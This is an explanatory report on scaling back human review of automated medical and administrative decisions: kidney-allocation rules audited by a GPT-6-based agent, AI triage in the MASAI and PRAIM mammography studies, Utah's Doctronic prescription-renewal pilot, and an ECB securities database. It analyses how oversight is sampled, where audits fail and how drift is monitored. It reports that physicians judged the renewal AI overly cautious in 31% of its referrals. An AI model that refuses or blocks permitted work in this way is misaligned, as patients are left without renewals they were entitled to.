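| Both sets gave the same answer | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the decision tree gave an answer | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the forest rules gave an answer | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | 6.5% | 70.4%, using a more complex model |

The Arbitrator made predictions for 20,181 kidneys (93.5%), and about 19% of those predictions were wrong. If it had answered only when both sets of rules agreed, it would have covered 79.4% of kidneys with an error rate of about 15%. In the study, a more complex model stood in for the experts who would review the deferred kidneys, so the results do not show how well people would handle these cases.

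The complex model did better on the deferred kidneys than the Arbitrator did on those where only one set of rules gave an answer. This can happen because a narrow interval means certainty about a group, not about one kidney. For one group of middling-to-poor kidneys, the interval ran from 49.9% to 66.3%. That is entirely below 2/3, so the rule recommends skipping the queue, although more than half of those kidneys would probably have gone to a patient in the normal order. The rule is still the better choice given how the researchers weighted the two kinds of error, but someone who heard that the system acts only when it is certain might expect it to be right more often than it is.

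Past decisions can also be a poor guide to what clinicians should do now. If surgeons used to refuse a type of kidney for reasons that later research has undermined, the model will learn to predict refusal, possibly with high confidence. Pollack and colleagues therefore had an AI agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6, compare the Arbitrator's 113 rules with 20 medical papers and guidance documents that the agent had selected. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and reversing eight.

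All eight reversals would keep in the queue kidneys that the original rules would have sent out of sequence. Six concern donors with high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury that may be temporary, and the agent cited studies in which such kidneys did not do worse after transplant. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize rules of this kind, so the number of creatinine reversals is unsurprising. They had also encouraged it to be permissive in keeping or reversing rules, and physicians have not yet checked its recommendations.

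If the Arbitrator followed all of these recommendations, 17,471 of the 20,181 resolved kidneys (86.6%) could still be automated. People would review the other 2,710, raising the share of all kidneys that need individual review from 6.5% to 19%. The audit would send back 32% of the kidneys where only one set of rules had given an answer, compared with 10% of those where both had agreed.

Checking 113 rules takes far less work than checking 20,181 kidneys, and it can reveal an error that affects every kidney in a group. But it cannot reveal a mistyped creatinine reading for one donor, and nobody would check that donor's kidneys individually if the rule had passed the audit. Reversing a rule is also risky. The agent argues for keeping high-creatinine kidneys in the queue based on how well they work after transplant, but the Arbitrator predicts whether anyone will accept them. If surgeons keep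 refusing these kidneys, more will deteriorate while the organisation works through the list.

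## Breast cancer screening with fewer human readers

Breast-screening programmes have already reduced human checking for real patients, while kidney allocation systems have so far been tested mostly on past cases. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although only about six women in 1,000 have cancer. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, an AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers. Some researchers now want to know whether the lowest-risk mammograms need a radiologist at all.

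### Double reading and where AI can enter

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. In the part of Sweden where the trial ran, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment, so the second opinion is less independent.

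In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A second radiologist therefore reads the mammograms of about 2,300 women for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

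AI can play several roles in this process. It can mark suspicious areas or warn a radiologist while two people still read each image, or it can replace one of the two readers. It can also triage images by giving each a risk score that determines whether one or two radiologists read it. Finally, AI can be the only reader of low-risk images, which fully automates those results, while radiologists read the rest.

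### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out. Software randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, and they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

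In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to look at the images before switching the marks on. For roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, radiologists were supposed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

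Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk score from the start, intending to bias them. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low, knowing that cancer was rare among such images, and to miss fewer cancers when the score was high.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
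| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (uncertainty range 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, and 76 of the additional recalls found cancer. The first analysis, after 80,000 women, had shown a 20% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better, partly because they found out what happened to the women they recalled. Most of the experiments on human–AI teams did not give people this feedback.

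An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. These cancers were the main outcome of the trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's protocol allowed a rate up to 20% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. This is good evidence that removing nearly half of the readings did no large harm, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

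The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the interval-cancer rates imply that only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group). This brings the known totals to about 420 and 355, although randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group.

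Standard reading would probably have found many of the remaining 65 at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and led to needless treatment. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Some of the results are reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the low-grade form most likely to be harmless did not increase. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48).

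### PRAIM and its safety net

The German study PRAIM was more than four times the size of MASAI, but its radiologists chose when to use the AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram. A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted the report using software from Vara, a German company whose researchers co-wrote the paper.

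The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without marks. If they recorded a normal result, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, which they had to accept or reject. The alert targets the radiologist's omission errors, and its marks cannot anchor the first reading because they appear only afterward.

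In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms were suspicious enough for the safety net. Radiologists read 2,233 of them as normal and then saw the alert. They changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

After adjustment, the estimated overall detection rate in the study was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (range 5.7% to 30.8%). The raw rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Adjustment also reversed the difference in recalls. The raw recall rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it, and the adjusted rates were 37.4 and 38.3.

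The adjustment was necessary because of how radiologists used the software. Some read the mammograms tagged as normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They did so because Vara's viewer lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study, and because consensus conferences were easier if everyone had used the same program. As a result, the group without AI received more of the suspicious images. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan to account for which radiologists had read each image and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. The new method gave the most weight to images that could easily have ended up in either group.

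Several checks supported the adjusted result, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should have been none. Still, the estimate depends on the researchers having identified everything that influenced the radiologists' choices. MASAI doesn't need that assumption because it assigned participants at random, so its raw counts can be compared directly. PRAIM has the advantage of variety, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, while MASAI used one reading centre and one type of machine.

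PRAIM's results also hint that a "normal" tag makes radiologists less likely to find a cancer. In the group read without AI support, the AI still processed the mammograms but radiologists didn't see its results, so the researchers knew which ones it would have tagged normal. Radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 such mammograms, or 23 per 100,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, or 13 per 100,000. At the higher rate, they would have found about 36.

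The tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But the numbers are small, and the images were not randomly assigned. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women (12 per 1,000, compared with 11), which would be surprising if they were simply accepting the tag.

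### Errors that surface years later

When screening misses a woman's cancer, she receives a normal result and has no reason to question it. If she finds a lump 14 months later and a hospital diagnoses cancer, the screening unit may never hear about it, since she does not have to return there for treatment.

Screening programs can close this gap by linking their files to a cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from a whole region. The linked records identify women who received a normal result and later developed cancer. Radiologists can then reread these women's old mammograms and, if the decision record includes the AI's score, check whether the AI rated them low-risk.

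Finding interval cancers through registry linkage is slow. MASAI's researchers planned to follow every woman for at least two years and then allow six months for diagnoses to reach the registry. The trial's four sites screened about 106,000 women in 20 months, so a faulty software update could affect that many women before interval cancers revealed the fault.

An interval cancer also doesn't always mean that someone misread the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. Those 82 cancers may have been invisible on a mammogram or may have grown afterwards. Conversely, radiologists may miss a slow-growing cancer and find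 it at the next screening, where it counts as a success.

### The selective-labels problem

Researchers who measure the accuracy of screening face the selective-labels problem, because the decision they are studying determines which women get a definitive test. Recalled women have further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy. The others do not, so nobody knows at the time whether their normal results were right. Allegheny County had the same problem with families its hotline screened out.

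Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, and radiologists recall 50 of them. An AI tested on the same mammograms flags 46 of those 50, plus 12 of the 20 that the radiologists missed. If researchers count only the 50 cancers found at screening, the radiologists appear to have caught all of them and the AI 92%, and the AI's 12 additional detections count as false alarms. In fact, the AI caught 58 of the 70 cancers (83%) and the radiologists 50 (71%).

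MASAI's radiologists recalled 39% of the 655 women in the AI's highest-risk category. In the trial's first 80,000 women, 72% of those recalled from this category had cancer. The rate was probably lower among those not recalled, since radiologists presumably recalled the most worrying cases, but these women are still worth following. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know whether the radiologists were right, and planned to investigate after two to three years of follow-up.

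For many women who were not recalled, follow-up over time can show whether cancer was missed. The Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening* examined women whom both radiologists had cleared despite a high AI score, and counted them as cancer-free only after two more normal screenings. Testing some of the women who were not recalled is faster but more expensive. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* randomly assigned women with a normal mammogram result but an AI score in the top 6.9% to have an MRI scan or not.

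The error rate a study reports depends partly on how long it follows women after screening. According to *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, two of six studies counted only cancers found at screening, while the other four also counted interval cancers from the next 12 or 24 months. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, followed women for 39 months. The first radiologist caught 43.7% of the cancers and the AI caught 54.1%. Both figures are lower than MASAI's, but a longer follow-up counts more cancers as missed, and each figure describes a single reader.

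### Letting AI read low-risk mammograms alone

The idea of a "no radiologist" stream is older than these trials. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish simulation from 2020 in which AI alone cleared the mammograms with the lowest scores, which could halve radiologists' work. A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI and PRAIM, but their results make the case for such a stream much stronger.

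Of the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 39,996 were in the AI group, and 30,464 of those (76%) had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found six cancers among them, or about one per 5,000 mammograms. At 50 mammograms an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues use in their estimates, finding one cancer takes about 100 hours of reading. Most of MASAI's radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. One who read only low-scoring images at that pace would find about one cancer a year, which would make it hard to stay alert.

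Radiologists could save more lives by spending those hours elsewhere. Among mammograms scored 8 or 9, a single radiologist found one cancer in every 212. Giving all 6,351 a second reader would take about a fifth of the readings used for the low-scoring group. Even if no readings were moved, missing the six cancers would have left the AI group with 238 detected cancers, compared with 203 in a control group of almost the same size.

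Human reading also harms some healthy women. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. The other 1,885 had further tests, and sometimes a biopsy, that they didn't need. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with seven across the whole group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have done 56.7% less reading.

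The low counts may reflect inattention. In MASAI, a single radiologist read each low-scoring mammogram, could see the score, and may have missed cancers beyond the six found. But removing radiologists loses only the cancers they would have found, so the relevant number is how many they would find if they read carefully. The PRAIM group without AI gives a rough estimate, since two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing a tag. They found 23 cancers per 100,000, close to the 20 per 100,000 in MASAI. The two studies used different software and populations, but neither suggests a large hidden loss.

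An AI that receives only the images cannot take into account symptoms that women report, such as a lump that may not show on the mammogram. Among the MASAI women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls were due to reported symptoms. A programme could ask every woman about symptoms and refer anyone who reports one to a radiologist, but it would have to set this up before removing the reader who currently takes reported symptoms into account.

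The software and the images can also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of* compares two versions of one product on the same Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%, so a cut-off that is safe for one version may not suit the next. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset its thresholds.

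A random audit would be a weak defence against such a fault, because missed cancers are so rare. If radiologists had read only 2% of MASAI's low-scoring mammograms, they would have had about an 11% chance of seeing any of the six cancers. Monitoring the scores is more practical. Transpara's makers had set it to give a score of 10 to about 10% of mammograms, but in MASAI it gave that score to 7.2%. A programme can detect a shift like that within weeks, without waiting for diagnoses, though it would still have to find out whether the shift matters. Lång and colleagues also planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run new versions on images with known outcomes.

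Responsibility is also unsettled. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to a radiologist meets established legal requirements, whereas the law and ethics of AI reading alone are uncertain. In ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, Jessie Gommers, who led the final MASAI analysis, says the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". That fairly describes what the trial tested, but it does not rebut the argument that a radiologist's time is more useful on a mammogram scored 9 than on one scored 2.

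### Evidence and policy in 2025 and 2026

Newer simulations give similar estimates of the share of cancers that would be missed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 three-dimensional breast scans from Norway's national programme. If radiologists had read only the scans that an AI rated as high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The six cancers in MASAI were 2.5% of the total in the AI group, and the 20 in PRAIM were 1.2%. None of these percentages includes cancers that nobody found at screening, so a programme that adopted AI-only reading would still need registry linkage to count them. Like Utah, which is phasing out physicians' review of prescription renewals, the programme could also remove radiologists in stages, starting with the scans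 that the AI scores lowest.

Regulatory approval of AI products does not settle how many people should read a mammogram. Transpara has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, and both Transpara and Vara's software have the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union. European guidelines recommend double reading, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological* noted in March 2026. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading can replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal consequences. In July 2026, an expert panel wrote in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that MASAI's results confirm a future role for AI-supported reading, which still involves a radiologist.

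Replacing one of the two readers is closer to routine use. Eisemann and colleagues cite ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger British trial that is now testing the same change with 700,000 women at 30 sites. The AI replaces the second reader, so a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

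## Utah's staged withdrawal of physician review from prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The plan has physicians approve every renewal at first, then check each one after it has gone to the pharmacy, and finally check only 5–10% of them. The plan goes further than the Swedish and German breast-screening studies, which kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal.

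### What the AI can renew

The state and the company signed the contract in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). It lists 192 medicines, from vitamin C and melatonin to the blood thinner apixaban, and includes no controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

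A patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the medicine's name and dose and compares them with records from Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing histories. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers satisfy clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal.

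The AI must refer the patient to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician. If the AI cannot read the label or match the name on it to the patient, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support.

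### The rules Utah waived

Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, which includes practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the contract. The division also suspended some professional-conduct rules for physicians whose names appear on the renewals, if they rely on the AI and do not deal directly with the patient.

Every renewal carries a physician's name. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". So in the later phases, the named physician may never have seen the case.

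The contract also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients. Doctronic promises to log every decision point for review, much as European rules require high-risk systems to keep automatic records. The state could use the log to work out how a bad renewal happened, but a patient who suspected one might find it harder to get the evidence.

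Utah can waive only its own rules. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### From approval to sampling

| Phase in the original agreement | Patients | Physician review | What happens to a wrong renewal |
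|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | A physician can stop it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | It takes effect, but a physician can correct it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | It takes effect, and usually no physician reviews it |

Phase 1 puts a human in the loop. In phase 2, supervision is retrospective, and in phase 3 most renewals are fully automated.

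Accounts of the pilot differ on whether 250 means patients in total or prescriptions for each type of medicine. It originally meant patients, since the signed agreement has physicians review decisions for "the first 250 patients", whatever they take. The state has since amended the agreement so that each medication group advances separately, after 250 of its prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to phase 2. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, phase 1 now requires at least 2,250 prescriptions.

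Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people return for a second or third medicine, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 patients.

Descriptions of Phase 2 also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case. The agreement sets no deadline for those reviews. A physician who reviews a case the same evening may be able to call the pharmacy before the patient collects the medicine, but if the review happens a month later, the patient may already have taken 30 doses.

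### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28%. When it referred a case for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the AI overly cautious the other 31%.

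For 1,000 requests, these percentages give roughly the following counts, assuming that all the cases the AI didn't approve were clinical referrals.

| AI's decision | Requests | First physician agreed | First physician did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 |

The AI and the first physician agreed on about 85% of all requests. The physicians approved about 74% of requests, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them that often. The AI therefore did some useful sorting, though less than the 91% might suggest.

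The 97% figure needs more caution because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If a renewal had needed approval from both physicians, the rate could not have exceeded 91%. For 22 of the 720 renewals the AI recommended (about 3%), neither physician found the renewal appropriate on the information available.

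These may not have been dangerous mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that the disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic supplied the analyses, using a published rating method.

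### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a patient taking apixaban has a serious bleed. A hospital doctor stops the medicine, but the patient misunderstands and later asks Doctronic for a renewal without mentioning the bleed. The bottle and the dispensing history match, so the AI recommends renewal. A physician reads the same history and answers, then approves the renewal. This case counts as agreement in the pilot's statistics, although both the AI and the physician are wrong.

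The hospital's notes could have revealed the mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such notes may show that a doctor has stopped a medicine even though the prescription still looks active in dispensing data. Full health records can also contain laboratory results, blood-pressure trends, allergies and diagnoses that the patient does not mention. The reviewing physician sees the same flawed data as the software, as Michigan's fraud investigators did.

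The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needed them to agree with the AI at a high rate before it could move to the next phase. That doesn't mean they approved renewals dishonestly. They also judged recommendations the AI had already made, which may encourage the over-reliance on AI that some experiments with physicians have found.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The comparison is sensible, because if physicians often disagree about borderline renewals, 91% may be close to the best achievable score. But physicians who rely on the same incomplete history can agree with one another and all be wrong.

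Doctronic's application to the state had also relied on agreement with clinicians. It cited a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Pavelle and his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, were among the study's authors. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, and matching a clinician's plan does not show that the patient got better.

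Outside physicians would provide stronger evidence if they had the full medical record and decided on each renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation. They would need to review cases where Doctronic's physicians agreed with the AI as well as cases where they disagreed. Researchers could also link renewals to later hospital admissions, as breast-screening programmes link their files to cancer registries.

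### What a clean sample would establish

Suppose physicians had reviewed 250 decisions and found no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of *n* error-free decisions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on the error rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For 250 decisions, the bound is about 1.2%. At that error rate, 250 correct decisions in a row would happen only one time in 20, so a higher rate is hard to reconcile with the result. Dividing 3 by the number of decisions gives a quick approximation of the bound.

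| Decisions reviewed, with no errors | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Chance of seeing no errors if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.7% | 84% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 11% |

An error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions would probably not appear in phase 1 as originally designed. Even with 1,000 patients in phase 2, there would be a 37% chance that it did not appear. If the service later handled 100,000 renewals a year, an error rate of 0.3% would mean 300 wrong decisions annually.

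The first row matters because a wrong renewal is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary referral. If the AI recommends renewal in 72% of cases, it would recommend only about 180 renewals in 250 requests. Even if none of those were wrong, the true error rate among recommended renewals could still be 1.7%.

These bounds also assume that reviewers notice every error. If they noticed only 60% of errors, finding none in 250 reviews would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 2%.

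With 250 patients and 192 medicines, each medicine would have about 1.3 patients on average. Even if all the medicines were equally popular, about 52 would have no patients by chance. Requests would probably cluster around common medicines, leaving more medicines with no patients. Showing that the error rate for one medicine was below 1% would take about 300 error-free reviews of that medicine, or more than 57,000 reviews for the whole list.

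That standard is probably too strict. The AI asks similar questions about many medicines, so good performance with one blood-pressure tablet is some evidence about how it will perform with another. But averaging performance across the whole list gives a mistake with vitamin C the same weight as a mistake with the blood thinner apixaban.

Testing each group separately helps with this. The anticoagulant and antiplatelet class has five medicines, so 250 prescriptions would average 50 per medicine, compared with about six in the cardiovascular class, which has about 40 medicines. Groups that are prescribed less often will also stay under full review for longer. Still, 250 error-free prescriptions in a group would only put its error rate below about 1.2%.

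A sample also describes only the patients and software in it. The state's memorandum acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among users. The first people to try an AI service may be healthier, or better at describing their symptoms, than those who come later. The software may change too. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it overly cautious. That might be an improvement, but physicians would have tested the more cautious version, and the newly approved renewals would be those that version had classed as doubtful.

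In phase 3, the monthly sample would mainly catch common faults. With 10,000 renewals a month and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten renewals would be wrong. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Reviewing more anticoagulant renewals and fewer vitamin renewals would make better use of the same physicians' time.

Patients are unlikely to report the errors that remain. Someone whom the AI wrongly refuses can ask for a physician, but someone who wrongly gets a renewal has received what they asked for. A pharmacist is more likely to notice a wrong renewal, especially if the pharmacy's staff know the patient.

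### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. On 20 April 2026, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

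The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was already approving every renewal, so the pilot was operating at the standard of care. They cited the AI's clinical assessment, its referral rules and monthly reports from the company. They also said medical professionals had vetted the plan, and invited the board to review the data as it came in.

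The reply defends phase 1 reasonably well but answers the board's main concern less well, because the pilot is meant to find out whether that physician can be removed. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board urging it to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board still wanted the pilot stopped.

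The state's best argument is that without the AI, some patients may be unable to get renewals, and many ordinary renewals get little scrutiny. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to an estimate in the memorandum, and people who cannot get a renewal may stop taking medicines they need. When patients do get one, a covering doctor may have approved a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill from their own records. If the AI asks every patient about side effects and interactions, it could be more thorough than some of the care it replaces.

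The memorandum describes limits to this comparison. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember the patient. Old test results and medical notes also matter most in long-term illness. The office argued that the drug list reduced this risk by excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the memorandum identifies kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes medicine on the list.

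The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record or a free video visit with a clinician. It decided that this could exclude people who had no regular doctor or declined the visit. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and record why any refused. This would keep renewals available to these patients, but the AI would still make some decisions without the history that a record or visit could provide.

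The objections changed the pilot. Flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeat, had stayed on the list after vetting by the company and outside clinical experts. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about it and several other medicines, and the state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches. Reviewing individual cases would have found such problems slowly, because the first 250 patients might have included only one person taking flecainide, or none.

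For blood thinners such as apixaban, the office proposed questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before every refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The office also proposed a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results. These measures would keep clinicians involved where mistakes could do the most harm, even if clinicians stopped approving most other renewals.

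The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for claims about renewals under the pilot. The agreement itself preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies.

### Independent review and the next pilots

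Utah has begun an independent evaluation to check the results Doctronic reported. In an earlier outside test, specialists tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities, but the state concluded that the existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

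The Doctronic agreement requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate for advancing. Utah has adopted stricter conditions for its newer pilots in which AI can start treatment, such as one for mild acne. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription. Before moving to retrospective review, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases without missing any of the conditions that should make it stop. Doctronic would meet the 95% threshold with its 97% figure but not with its 91% figure, so the state has to specify how it counts a second opinion. A severe adverse event in these pilots returns every case to physician review.

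In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Stevens (2026) describes projects covering prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

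Doctronic's original 12-month term also ended in October. An extension required a new decision from the state, which appears to have announced neither a decision nor a move to phase 2 by early December 2026.

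## A securities database that learns from its log of corrections

In Utah, the rate at which physicians agree with the AI helps determine how long they keep reviewing it. Reviewers' decisions can also serve as training data. At the European Central Bank (ECB), a team used more than a million past corrections to a database of bonds, shares and funds to train a model that predicts which records need correcting next. If staff follow such a model's suggestions and a later version is trained on their decisions, the later version can learn the earlier one's mistakes as correct answers.

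### From a correction to a training example

The Centralised Securities Database (CSDB) covers about 7 million live securities and 49 million that have matured or ended early. Each record includes the amount outstanding, the issue and maturity dates, dividends and the issuer's country. The data comes from commercial providers, national central banks and other sources, and an algorithm selects the most plausible value for each field. Checking so many records by hand is almost impossible without far more experts, according to *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022).

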